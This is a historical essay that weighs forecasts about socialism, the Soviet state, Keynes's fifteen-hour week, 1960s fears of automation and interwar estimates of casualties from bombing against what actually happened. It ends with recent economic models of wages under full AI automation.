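Eugen Richter, a liberal leader in the German parliament, described the same kind of society as a failure. In his *Pictures of the Socialistic Future* (1891), a loyal socialist bookbinder keeps a diary of the revolution in Berlin. The new state pays everyone equally, and soon the engineers, doctors, teachers and skilled workmen leave for Switzerland, England and America. The government then forbids people of working age to emigrate, arguing that they owe the state for their education. It sends troops to the frontiers with orders to shoot fugitives.

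In the workshops, workers elect their own foremen, who are careful not to offend anyone. When the bookbinder urges his mates to work harder, they ask why anyone should slave for 50 million people and get back one fifty-millionth of the extra product. The small communes of the previous section had a milder form of this problem, since a member of a hundred-person commune got back a hundredth. Embezzlement rises sevenfold, which one of the bookbinder's colleagues attributes to people having no honest way to better themselves.

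Meanwhile the chancellor has to clean his own boots and sew on his own buttons. When the cabinet refuses him a servant in the name of equality, he resigns. According to a press notice printed with Richter's book, counter-revolution and foreign invasion eventually overthrow the regime. Another reviewer, in the *Spectator*, thought the story reasonable "if men remain as they are now", but admitted that socialists could reject that assumption.

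Richter and Bakunin both expected socialism to go wrong because people would pursue their own interests, but they made nearly opposite predictions about its leaders. Bakunin thought they would become a new aristocracy. Richter worked out how engineers and embezzlers would behave, but he took the socialists' promise of equality at face value for the cabinet and mocked it by depicting ministers who could not get anyone to polish their boots.

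### Lenin's bookkeepers

Vladimir Lenin wrote *State and Revolution* in August and September 1917, while hiding from the Russian government that his party overthrew a few weeks later. He accepted that workers would need a state for a time, but said it should begin to wither away immediately. Officials would earn a workman's wage, and voters could recall them at any time. *The Last Great Utopian* (Willoughby, 2024) quotes a passage in which Lenin called "accounting and control" the main thing needed for the first phase of communist society. He argued that capitalism had already simplified this work to checking, recording and issuing receipts, which any literate person who knew the four rules of arithmetic could do.

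Just before his party had to run the state, Lenin predicted that the work would be simple. If he was right, Bakunin's worry largely disappears, because officials whom anyone can replace have little power over everyone else. Willoughby objects that even if the tasks were that simple, Lenin's transitional state would have to administer far more than any capitalist state did.

Alexander Bogdanov, a former Bolshevik, was better at forecasting machines than institutions. In a chapter from the 1919 edition of his economics textbook, he expected electricity to replace steam and scientists to find ways of releasing atomic energy. Amelia Davenport, who republished the chapter with an introduction as *Socially Organized Society* (2019), also credits him with foreseeing instant wireless conversation across any distance. She calls his predictions stunningly accurate and notes that the textbook's first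 edition dates from the 1890s. The forecasts are good but probably later than she implies, because she republished the 1919 text, and its passage on atomic energy mentions radium, which was discovered only at the end of 1898.

Bogdanov also thought that self-regulating machines would hardly be used in peacetime industry under capitalism, because they would cost too much to be profitable. They are now common in capitalist factories. He predicted that a socialist society would have no compulsion and, as Davenport summarises it, that a great statistical bureau would coordinate work through comradely discipline. The country where he published this did create a central planning bureau, but compulsion there increased.

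### Russia after 1917

The state grew quickly instead of withering away. By common estimates, the number of government employees rose from about half a million in 1917 to more than two million in 1921, while the number of industrial workers roughly halved. Some of the new officials, however, were clerks whose firms the state had taken over. Lenin's party set up an inspectorate so that ordinary workers and peasants could supervise officials, but it became such a large bureaucracy that in 1923 he proposed cutting it to three or four hundred people.

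Equal pay did not last long either. In the spring of 1918 Lenin agreed to pay specialists far more than workers and admitted that this broke with the principles of the Paris Commune. A ceiling on the salaries of party members survived until 1932, but leading officials already had better rations and housing. In 1931 Joseph Stalin, by then the country's ruler, attacked equal wages as a mistake. Special shops supplied officials while ordinary people queued. Bakunin was right that officials would become privileged, and Soviet leaders did not live like Richter's chancellor with his bundle of old clothes.

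Bakunin was less accurate about who would form the elite. He expected scientists and engineers, but party officials held the power, and in 1928 and 1930 the Soviet government put prominent engineers on trial as saboteurs. Technical training became common among party officials only later.

Between 1918 and 1921 the government tried something close to an economy without markets, a policy later known as War Communism. It nationalised industry, banned most private trade, took grain from the peasants by force and in 1920 turned some army units into labour armies. Industrial output fell to about a fifth of its level before the First World War, though civil war and blockade explain much of the collapse. In March 1921, after peasant uprisings and a revolt by the sailors at Kronstadt, the government replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell what was left. That October Lenin wrote that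 his party had expected to organise production and distribution directly by state order in a country of small peasants, and that "experience has proved that we were wrong".

The treatment of the peasants is also the clearest test of the first exchange between Bakunin and Marx. The constitution of 1918 gave the towns one deputy for every 25,000 voters and the provinces one for every 125,000 inhabitants. For most of the 1920s the government otherwise followed something like Marx's advice, because it needed the peasants' grain and could not easily take it. Late in 1929 it felt strong enough to force them into collective farms, and the famine that followed killed at least five million people. Marx's defenders can say that Stalin did what Marx had warned against, but Bakunin would have asked who could stop him.

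Richter's best forecast was that a socialist state would guard its border to keep people in. More than a million people left Russia during and after the civil war, most of them because they had lost it or feared the winners. The government soon required official permission to leave, and in 1934 it made flight abroad a capital crime. For a while in the 1970s, it also charged educated emigrants for their schooling. A modern introduction to Richter's novel compares his border patrols with the Berlin Wall, which East Germany built in 1961, seventy years after the book. East Germany matches the novel better than Soviet Russia does, because skilled East Germans had been leaving in large numbers for higher pay, as in the novel.

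In other ways Richter was far off. The socialists in his novel disband the army, hold elections and let workers choose their managers. Soviet authorities appointed factory managers, and from late 1932 a worker could lose his job, his ration card and his factory housing for a single day's unexcused absence. The novel's regime soon falls to a great strike, a foreign invasion and a counter-revolution, but the Soviet one lasted until 1991. Richter underestimated how much a government can do about slack work and discontent if nobody can vote it out.

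In 1936 Stalin announced that the Soviet Union had abolished the exploiting classes. By Marx's reasoning the state should then have lost its purpose. Over the next two years the secret police shot nearly 700,000 people, and in 1939 Stalin explained that the state had to remain because capitalist countries surrounded it. Some Marxists argued that classes had not really gone, because the officials had become a new class, but Bakunin had predicted this in 1873.

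### Planning without prices

Lenin thought a literate clerk could do the arithmetic needed to run a socialist economy. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth" that the clerk would have no meaningful numbers to work with. His argument would apply even if every worker were diligent and every official honest.

Suppose a planner can make a batch of ploughs in two ways:

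- method A takes 10 tonnes of steel and 100 hours of labour
- method B takes 6 tonnes of steel and 180 hours of labour

Method A saves 80 hours and uses 4 more tonnes of steel. Which method is better depends on how many hours of labour a tonne of steel is worth. At 10 hours a tonne, A uses the equivalent of 200 hours and B uses 240. At 30 hours a tonne, A uses 400 and B uses 360. The planner may know every quantity exactly and still be unable to choose, because the value of the steel depends on what else people could make with it.

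In a market, the price of steel reflects the competing bids of everyone who wants it. Mises accepted that a socialist society could let people trade consumer goods, so bread and shoes could have prices. But if the state owned all the steel, machines and land, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. He considered counting the hours of labour that went into the steel instead. That method ignores the scarcity of the ore, and it treats an hour of skilled work as equal to an hour of any other unless someone sets a conversion rate. Bellamy's sliding hours would have produced a rate for labour, but his system had nothing similar for ore.

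The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the main socialist reply in 1936 and 1937. He argued that a price is only a rate at which one thing can be had in place of another, and that a planning board can set a price for steel without a market in it. The board announces provisional prices and tells managers to treat them as given, to choose the cheapest method and to expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board then raises the price of steel if there is a shortage and lowers it if there is a surplus. In the plough example, the board could start at 10 hours a tonne. If every workshop ordered steel for method A and the steel ran out, the board would raise the price until enough workshops switched to method B.

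Lange's reply answers the argument in its purest form, because it shows where the missing number could come from. Friedrich Hayek responded in 1945 that much of the relevant knowledge emerges only when people trade. Willoughby, who is sympathetic to socialism, accepts this and adds that no enterprise in a large economy can be sure beforehand that its customers will like what it makes. Soviet planners dealt with this problem by not letting customers refuse the goods. The managers in Lange's scheme would also need a reason to obey the rules and report honestly when nobody's own money is at stake. Lange thought the real danger of socialism was the bureaucratisation of economic life.

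The Soviet record does not settle whether Mises was right. War Communism came closest to the economy he described, but it operated during a war. After 1921 the country had money again, and its planners could look up prices abroad. It then industrialised quickly, with great loss of life, and went on producing for sixty years. That would refute a forecast of early collapse, but Mises had claimed only that planners could not tell waste from economy, which is harder to check from outside.

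### Bakunin's record as a prophet

Bakunin's book *Statehood and Anarchy* is usually quoted on the workers' state, but it also contains a forecast about Italy. In *Notes on Bakunin's Book Statehood and Anarchy*, a fuller version of Marx's notes, Marx copied out the claim that "perhaps nowhere is the social revolution as close as in" Italy. Bakunin's reason was that Italy had two or three million urban workers and some twenty million landless peasants, all desperately poor, and hardly any of the well-paid workers who made the German and Swiss labour movements timid. He acted on this forecast in 1874 by travelling to Bologna to join an insurrection, which failed. Mussolini's regime later ended parliamentary government in Italy, and a commentary in Bakunin's *On Anarchy* points out that Russia and Spain, two more of the countries he had counted on, also became dictatorships.

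He thought social revolution was not far off in England either. He wrote that the new German Empire must conquer or be conquered, and within 75 years both had happened. But he also said Germany would be a source of despotism for as long as it remained a state, whatever its constitution, which has not been true of the Federal Republic. Anarcho's *Review of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy* credits him with correctly predicting that electoral politics would put "one or two workers" into the German parliament and would not be dangerous. That number was far too low, as the Social Democrats were the largest party there by 1912, with 110 seats. Bakunin was perhaps right that elections would tame them, since they voted for the war in 1914.

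Shatz is more generous, arguing that Bakunin identified with remarkable accuracy the kind of country where the great twentieth-century revolutions would break out: poor, with a large peasantry and a discontented educated class. Russia and China fit this description well, whereas Marx had expected the workers of industrial countries to lead. Bakunin therefore predicted the type of country better than Marx did, but he did badly on which country and when. He was most accurate about what officials would do once they had power, which he could reason about without knowing dates or national character.

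### Was Russia a fair test?

Marx's defenders say that Russia proves little about his theory. In his notes on Bakunin, Marx wrote that a radical social revolution is possible only where capitalist production has given industrial workers "at least an important position" in the population. He mocked Bakunin for making will, not economic conditions, the foundation of revolution. In 1917 Russia had about three million factory workers in a population of some 150 million. It was also losing a world war and close to civil war. Willoughby declines to judge Marx and Engels by the Soviet experience for similar reasons.

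Russian Marxists who opposed Lenin said much the same at the time, so the defence is more than an excuse invented afterwards. *Russian anarchism and the Bolshevization of Bakunin in the early Soviet period* quotes one of them, Pavel Akselrod, who in 1919 called Bolshevism "a savage and pernicious throwback to Bakuninism". He meant that Lenin had tried to skip a stage of history by force of will.

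Poverty is also a rival explanation for the Soviet bureaucracy. In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937), Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army and was by then in exile, compared the bureaucracy to a policeman appointed to manage a long queue at a poorly stocked shop, who sees to his own needs first. Russia's past is another explanation. According to *Anarchism and Marxism in the Russian Revolution*, European radicals of Bakunin's day regarded Russia as the continent's worst tyranny, with no free cities or real limits on the crown. Both causes may have contributed a good deal to Soviet despotism.

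But this defence concedes that Marx's forecast of the revolution itself failed. He had written that revolution was *possible* only under certain conditions, yet Lenin's party took power without them and kept it. No industrial country had the revolution he expected, so his forecast of what would follow it was never tested.

Czechoslovakia, which had a large industrial working class and a democratic past, is the closest case to the missing test. Its Communists won 38% of the vote in a free election in 1946 and took full power in 1948, more than two years after Soviet troops had left. Within a few years the country had privileged officials, political trials and a fortified border. The Soviet government pressed its own model on the country throughout, so this is weak evidence about what Czechoslovak workers would have built by themselves, but it does count against the idea that Russian poverty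 and history explain everything.

Russia is a fairer test of Bakunin, because he made his forecast about every state, rich or poor, without conditions. That also made the forecast too broad. He expected elected representatives of the workers to become despots just as surely as revolutionary dictators would. Socialist parties with Marxist roots later governed several European countries for long periods. Their leaders no doubt liked holding office as much as other politicians did, but they faced rival parties, independent courts and newspapers they did not own. The Swedish Social Democrats, who had led the government almost without a break for 44 years, left office after losing the 1976 election.

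## Keynes's fifteen-hour week and the automation alarm of the 1960s

The British economist John Maynard Keynes thought capitalism would free people from drudgery without the change in factory ownership that Bellamy, Lenin and other socialists had counted on. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published as the Great Depression set in, Keynes predicted that events would prove two kinds of pessimist wrong: revolutionaries who believed only violent change could save society, and reactionaries who thought the economy too fragile for any experiment.

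In the essay, Keynes predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and that people would then need to work only about fifteen hours a week.

Keynes based the first forecast on compound growth. He estimated that the world's capital would multiply about seven and a half times in a century if it grew by 2% a year, and that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year even in Europe. To illustrate compounding, he used the roughly £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I invested from the treasure Francis Drake brought home from Spain's empire in 1580. He calculated that at 3¼% a year it would have grown to about £4 billion by 1930, roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments.

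The second forecast also depends on a claim about what people want. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying such needs puts them above others. He admitted that relative needs may be insatiable, but he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and prefer to spend their energy on something other than getting richer.

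Others, including the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller, made similar forecasts. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* notes that people usually misquote Keynes's. He thought most people would be unhappy with no work at all, so society should share out whatever work remained, and a ration of three hours a day, or fifteen a week, would be enough for most of them. He was also less definite about the date than his critics suggest, since he expected the economic problem to be solved "or be at least within sight of solution" by 2030.

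### Incomes and hours since 1930

Keynes's range of fourfold to eightfold growth in a century requires 1.4% to 2.1% a year. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) reports in *The 15-Hour Week* that Britain's real income per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, which is growth of 2.1% a year. Consumption per person, which is closer to what Keynes meant by a standard of life, rose by a factor of 4.7. British growth has been much slower since 2011, but Britain had already reached Keynes's range by that year, two decades early. US national accounts put income per person in the early 2020s at roughly seven times the 1930 figure.

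This was a better forecast than it may now seem. British income per person had grown by only about 1% a year in the decades before 1914, and at that rate it would not have tripled in a century. Keynes also assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but the Second World War followed, and the world's population has quadrupled since he wrote. Incomes still rose as he expected, so his defenders can hardly blame those failed assumptions for his error about working hours.

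British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year. To reach that in a century, hours had to fall by 1.2% a year, but they fell by about 0.4%.

*Technology and the American Economy*, the 1966 report of a national commission on automation, shows average American working hours falling from 2,440 a year in 1930 to 1,999 in 1964, or about 0.6% a year. If that trend had continued, Americans would be working about 26 hours a week in 2030. But the decline slowed, and recent figures are around 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week.

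Keynes was right that working hours would fall. According to Our World in Data (2024), the average worker in today's rich countries worked between 2,700 and 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and works between 1,300 and 1,800 now. But much of that reduction had already happened by 1930, so the full series makes his forecast look better than it was.

His two forecasts are also harder to achieve together than they look. If income rises eightfold while hours fall from 2,500 to 780, and the same share of the population works, each hour has to produce about 26 times as much (8 × 2,500/780). If income rises fourfold, each hour has to produce 13 times as much. Productivity would have to grow by between 2.6% and 3.3% a year for a century. American output per hour grew by 3.2% a year during the exceptional boom between 1947 and 1965.

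A more charitable reading is that Keynes meant the income people *could* have if they kept working long hours. In 2011 Britain had five times its 1931 income and a 35-hour week. On the same rough assumptions, a fifteen-hour week would have given it about 2.2 times its 1931 income (5.15 × 780/1,840), so people content with twice the income of 1931 could have had Keynes's working week.

### Why people kept working

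In Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes*, economists commenting on the essay offered several explanations. One is that new goods created new wants. Few British households had a refrigerator in 1931, hardly any had a television, and nobody could buy a cheap flight to Spain. Keynes treated absolute needs almost as a list that people could finish, but inventors kept adding to it. The rise in consumption fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because without new goods people might have bought more of the old ones.

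Status competition is the explanation Keynes came closest to giving, since he accepted that relative needs have no limit. In the 1990s Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students and staff at Harvard whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income. Far fewer would accept shorter holidays in order to have longer ones than other people. If people compare incomes more than they compare free time, each has a reason to work longer hours than would be best for the group. The answers were hypothetical and came from an unusual group, so they show that the motive exists but not how many hours it adds.

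Higher pay can lead people to work fewer hours or more. If hourly pay doubles from £10 to £20, someone who used to work 40 hours can earn the old £400 in 20, which is a reason to work less. Economists call this the income effect. But each hour off now costs £20 in lost pay instead of £10, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Theory alone can't show which effect is stronger. Keynes in effect assumed that the income effect would be much stronger.

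Time diaries from British men aged 20 to 59 suggest that it did not, at least among the better educated. In 1974 men with more education did an average of 320 minutes of paid work a day, counting all seven days of the week, and men with less education did 356. By 2014 the average had risen to 332 minutes for the better educated, who could best afford leisure, and fallen to 318 for the others. The diaries don't show whether better-educated men worked more for the money or because their jobs had become more interesting or more competitive.

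Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s, "when working hours stopped falling". Employees whose pay has barely risen can't afford to work much less, but Crafts's figures fit this explanation badly. By 1981 British income per person had almost tripled and men's hours had fallen by only about a sixth, so Keynes's forecast was already failing before the period this explanation covers. Men's hours then hardly changed in the 1980s but fell by another tenth between 1991 and 2011. Inequality also doesn't explain why the people who received the gains kept working.

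People may also value work for itself. Keynes thought so, and he feared that a life of leisure would cause something like a general nervous breakdown. Retirement provides some fairly reassuring evidence. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015, people aged 65 and 70 rated their life satisfaction at about 7.8 out of 10, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But someone who retires when his friends do, after forty years in a job, is in a very different position from a thirty-year-old with nothing to do.

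### Leisure at the end of life

Crafts argues that critics of Keynes have overlooked the leisure people gained in retirement. A 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement at the death rates and retirement habits of 1931, and 16.4 years at those of 2011. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work and sleep rose from about 169,000 to 268,000, or by 58%. Crafts calculates that Keynes might have predicted a rise of 53%, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s thought possible. On this measure, these men gained more free time than Keynes would have expected.

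The comparison favors Keynes because most of the longer retirement comes from men living longer, which gives them more free time even if they work as much over their lives as their grandfathers did. Expected lifetime hours of paid work fell by 25%, from about 106,000 to 79,000. Crafts's version of Keynes's forecast implied a fall of two-thirds, to about 35,000.

Some of the time outside paid work also went on housework. When Crafts excludes it, he finds that men's expected leisure rose by about 42%, and he thinks Keynes would have expected 56%. Keynes was writing about men, and he did not foresee that married women would take paid jobs in large numbers. In Britain, 10% of married women had paid jobs in 1931 and 49% did in 1971. Among Americans aged 25 to 54, men's average paid work fell from 44.7 to 40.1 hours a week between 1930 and 1970, while women's rose from 10.1 to 15.7. Together, an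 average man and woman did an hour more paid work a week in 1970 than in 1930.

Longer schooling also gives Keynes's prediction some support, but Crafts's figures leave it out because they start at age 20. Most English children left school at 14 in 1930. At 1931 working hours, four more years of education reduce lifetime paid work by about 10,000 hours.

Crafts also thinks long retirements help explain long working weeks, because people have to save for them. A man of 65 could expect 11.4 more years of life in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so in 2011 he needed about 1.6 times as much saved to live at the same level. The logic is sound, but Crafts doesn't measure how many extra hours people worked for this reason, and state pensions cover part of the cost.

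None of these explanations accounts for the whole gap, and the evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributes. New wants and the growing amount of pay lost by taking an hour off seem the most important, because they apply to rich and poor alike and to the whole period. Keynes correctly predicted how much people would be able to produce. The explanations all concern his further assumption that people would stop wanting more at about the point where he thought they had enough.

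### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that began from the same premise as Keynes but reached a frightening conclusion. The committee's writers, academics and activists included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student radical Tom Hayden. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's term for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee wrote during what the historian Andrew McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls an "automation panic".

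Keynes had described technological unemployment as temporary, lasting until society found new uses for labour and shared out the work. The committee thought it would be permanent. It reasoned roughly that most people get the right to consume by holding a job, so a worker replaced by a machine would fall back on a minimal income and buy less. Companies would then make fewer goods and other workers would lose their jobs too, so poverty would grow in a country that could produce enough for everyone.

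The committee supported this with figures. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, well above the historical average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%, and the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number. It said that private industry, "through its own efforts", had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. The committee expected that, as cybernation spread to services, "no significant job creation will take place in the private sector in coming years".

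"The Triple Revolution" mainly proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right. It also called for more teachers, public works and up to a million low-cost homes a year. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected that these job programmes suited the old economy of scarcity, because machines would take most of the new jobs as well.

### The commission's answer

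Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. The New York Review of Books pointed out that only two of its fourteen members were economists. One of them, however, was Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on growth. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

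The commission reported in February 1966 that machines had not caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. It argued from a simple relation:

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour + decline in hours per worker

The report projected that output per hour would rise by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours would fall by 0.3% or 0.4%. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep unemployment steady (2.8 + 1.9 − 0.4). In the late 1950s, output had grown much too slowly to do this under the conditions of that time. Tax cuts in 1964 raised demand, and unemployment fell even though productivity was still growing fast. According to Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment dropped from about 5% in August 1964 to 3.8% when the report came out.

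The commission argued that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but it acknowledged that some people suffered. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, and many of those who left went from rural poverty to urban poverty. The commission recommended a minimum family income and government jobs for people no one else would hire. So the two groups disagreed sharply about the cause of unemployment but much less about how to help the poor.

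### Employment after 1964

The forecast about private jobs was wrong. Private employers had about 49 million people on their payrolls in 1964, 62 million in 1975 and 111 million in 2000. The committee had also pointed to the falling share of Americans in the labour force, but that share soon began to rise and kept rising until 2000, mainly because more women took jobs.

Private employment kept growing even as defence spending fell from about 9% of national income in 1968 to about 5% by the late 1970s. This weakens one reply the committee could have made, that the Vietnam War was holding up demand. The committee had warned that military spending hid much of the problem, and the commission itself conceded that the war was helping to sustain demand.

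The commission's own projections were fairly accurate. Using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it expected 75.9 million people on non-farm payrolls in 1975, and the actual number was about 77 million. This was partly luck, because the commission had assumed 3% unemployment and the rate that year was 8.5%. The labour force had grown faster than the Bureau expected, which made up for the jobs lost in the recession.

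That recession exposes a weakness in the commission's account, which blamed any future rise in unemployment on public policy and so assumed that governments knew how to prevent one. In the 1970s governments faced high inflation and high unemployment together, and more spending would have made the inflation worse. But the high unemployment doesn't support the committee's account either. Productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973, so unemployment was high while machines were replacing labour more slowly than before.

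The committee was closest to being right about people who give up looking for work. In the mid-1960s about 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 were in the labour force, and about 89% are today. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to automation rather than foreign competition, disability benefits or criminal records. The decline is serious, but far smaller than the committee expected.

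### Machines that leave nothing to do

Keynes and the committee both underestimated how much work people would still want done, but their error is reassuring only as long as people are needed to do some of that work. Suppose a chair takes five hours to cut and five to finish. If a machine takes over the cutting, each chair needs half as much labour, and the workshop must sell twice as many chairs to employ as many people as before. If machines also do the finishing, the workshop needs no workers, however many chairs it sells.

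The employment record since 1930 comes entirely from a period when machines could do only some human work. People who left farms and factories found work in shops, schools and hospitals because machines could not do those jobs. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. They could not, so the following decades did not show what happens to employment when machines can do all of it.

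Economists now disagree about what would happen in an economy where computers could do all economically valuable work. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models such an economy. In the model, people may still have jobs, doing tasks that nobody wants to use computing power for, but their wages tend towards the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If a computer can do an hour of bookkeeping for $3, for example, few employers will pay a person $30 for it. Workers' share of total income also falls towards zero.

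Wages could still be high if computing remained scarce. If computers earn far more designing drugs than keeping accounts, it is more profitable to leave the accounts to people, even if computers are better at both. Optimists often rely on this principle, called comparative advantage. In a 2025 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett replied that the principle guarantees people something useful to do but not a wage they can live on. If machine workers multiply while land and other resources stay limited, one more human worker may add very little to output. Barnett is right about the principle, but whether wages would fall that far depends on how cheap computing becomes, and we cannot learn that from employment records.

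Other economists doubt that the last human tasks will disappear soon. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat production as a chain limited by its weakest link, so the slow tasks left to people hold output back even when machines do most tasks very well. In their model, automation speeds up growth only gradually, making output just 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been. This doesn't contradict Restrepo, who assumes computers can do everything. But the 4% depends on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that mainly from the past, when machines could do far fewer kinds of work.

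If nearly all income did go to the owners of machines, how everyone else fared would depend on who the owners were. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that inequality would then keep growing unless governments taxed capital heavily and cooperated to stop it moving abroad. The Ad Hoc Committee wanted a guaranteed income for much the same reason in 1964, but American employers went on to hire millions more people.

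## The bombers that were expected to end civilisation

In the 1930s, British politicians of all parties expected bombers to wipe out European civilisation. Officials made numerical estimates of the threat, so we can check each part of the forecast against the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941.

### Why the bomber seemed unstoppable

The Italian general Giulio Douhet set out the best-known version of the theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that bombers can approach from any direction, so a defender would need far more aircraft than the attacker to guard every town. He concluded that a country should build bombers and strike first at enemy cities with explosives, fire bombs and gas. He expected the people under attack to make their government sue for peace before the armies had properly begun to fight.

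Douhet supported this with arithmetic. He assumed that a bomb containing 100 kilograms of explosive would destroy everything within 25 metres, so a hundred of them would destroy a circle 500 metres across. The hundred small circles have the same total area as the large one (100 × 25² = 250²), but they would cover it only if they left no gaps and did not overlap.

The book had no English edition until 1942, and British air officers reached similar conclusions mostly from the German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. As many as 300,000 people sheltered in Underground stations on one night in February 1918. In 1924 a government committee reviewed such behaviour and concluded that bombing's effect on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage.

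In a House of Commons debate on disarmament on 10 November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then Lord President of the Council, said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs. "The bomber will always get through," he said. According to the text published by Speakola, he thought the question was whose morale the first bombing would shatter quickest. He warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.

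In *It's that quote again — II* (Airminded, 2019), the historian Brett Holman traced the sentence through British newspapers. Few papers quoted it at first, but in the articles he found from 1932 to 1934, nobody who quoted it disagreed with it. When the government proposed a larger air force in July 1934, both sides of the debate accepted the forecast but drew opposite policies from it. Labour politicians used Baldwin's words to argue that more aircraft would be no defence. Baldwin replied that some bombers would always get through, but that a strong air force might convince an attacker that the raid was not worth the losses.

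Baldwin's claim was reasonable in 1932, when fighter pilots had to find bombers by patrolling and looking. British scientists first demonstrated radar in 1935, and by the summer of 1940 the British were using it to guide fighters to German formations. The Germans lost so many aircraft that they turned mainly to night raids, in which most of their bombers got through.

### Whether the fear was new

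In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor claims that no fear of technological apocalypse took hold among the public until just after the First World War. He thinks the "coal question", a Victorian worry that coal would run out, made almost no impression outside intellectual circles. That understates its impact, since William Stanley Jevons's 1865 book on the subject led to debates in Parliament and a royal commission. But Jevons expected Britain to lose its industrial lead, which is far less than the end of civilisation.

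Fear of air war itself is a better counterexample. In H. G. Wells's *The War in the Air*, which a popular magazine serialised in 1908, German airships bomb New York and the fighting spreads until civilisation collapses everywhere. In 1909 and 1913, people across Britain reported seeing German airships that were not there. Governments had agreed at The Hague in 1899 to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. So the idea had a large audience before 1914. Landau-Taylor is right only if he means that no such fear had dominated politics for years at a time.

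He also thinks fear of city bombing was the exception after 1918 and that most people feared modern weapons in general, but the British evidence is against him. In the 1932 debate he quotes, both Baldwin and Labour's deputy leader, Clement Attlee, said it was air warfare that would destroy civilisation. J. M. Spaight, a former Air Ministry official, recalled in *The Bomber Saves Civilization* that one member of Parliament suggested in 1937 that air war might save civilisation. Spaight thought that "not one person in a thousand" would have agreed.

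### The official calculation

Richard Titmuss reconstructed the government's estimates in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a volume of Britain's official history of the war. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, assumed an attack lasting sixty days that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The sum behind these totals was roughly:

600 tons of bombs a day × 60 days × 50 casualties a ton = 1,800,000 casualties

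The 600 is inferred from the totals. The Air Staff's own figure that year was 644 tons, which Titmuss explains in *The Expected Attack*. The Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. It assumed that a third of this would fall on France, and made further deductions for British defences, bad weather and forced landings.

The figure of 50 casualties per ton was much weaker. In a footnote to *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss traces it to sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which caused 1,088 casualties. The Air Staff divided these by an estimated 21 tons of bombs, got 52, and rounded it to 50. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments were still using the figure to estimate casualties but no longer knew where it came from.

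Another official history put the bombs at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the ratio to 44 casualties a ton. The casualties also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Without them the ratio is 38. Another 123 casualties came from a single disaster at a printing works in Long Acre on 28 January 1918 (described in Jones, 2015, *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*). Excluding those too lowers the ratio to 33. Planners had no good reason to leave Long Acre out, because bombs would hit crowded buildings again. But one building could shift the average by five casualties a ton, and the committee was extrapolating from 21 tons of bombs to 36,000.

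The Air Staff could have chosen very different multipliers from the same war. Two daylight raids on London had caused 121 casualties a ton, and all the raids on Britain together had caused 16. A constant multiplier was also wrong in principle. As Titmuss points out, people would flee, die or go to hospitals elsewhere, so each later ton would fall on fewer people.

In late 1938 the Home Office raised its estimate from 50 casualties per ton of bombs to 72. It based the new figure on a few raids on Barcelona that March, when 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. Those raids had been far worse than usual. About six months after raising the estimate, the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole of the Spanish Civil War, showing that 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the planners who needed the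 lower figure ever saw it.

### Forecast and Blitz

In March 1939 the Air Ministry told hospital planners to expect 700 tons of bombs a day for the first fortnight, or nearly 10,000 tons in all. German aircraft dropped less than that on London in the whole war, according to Titmuss's chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*. Britain as a whole received about 57,000 tons by the end of 1941, more than the 36,000 tons in the sixty-day calculation. But these bombs fell over more than two years, and many fell outside the crowded districts the planners had in mind.

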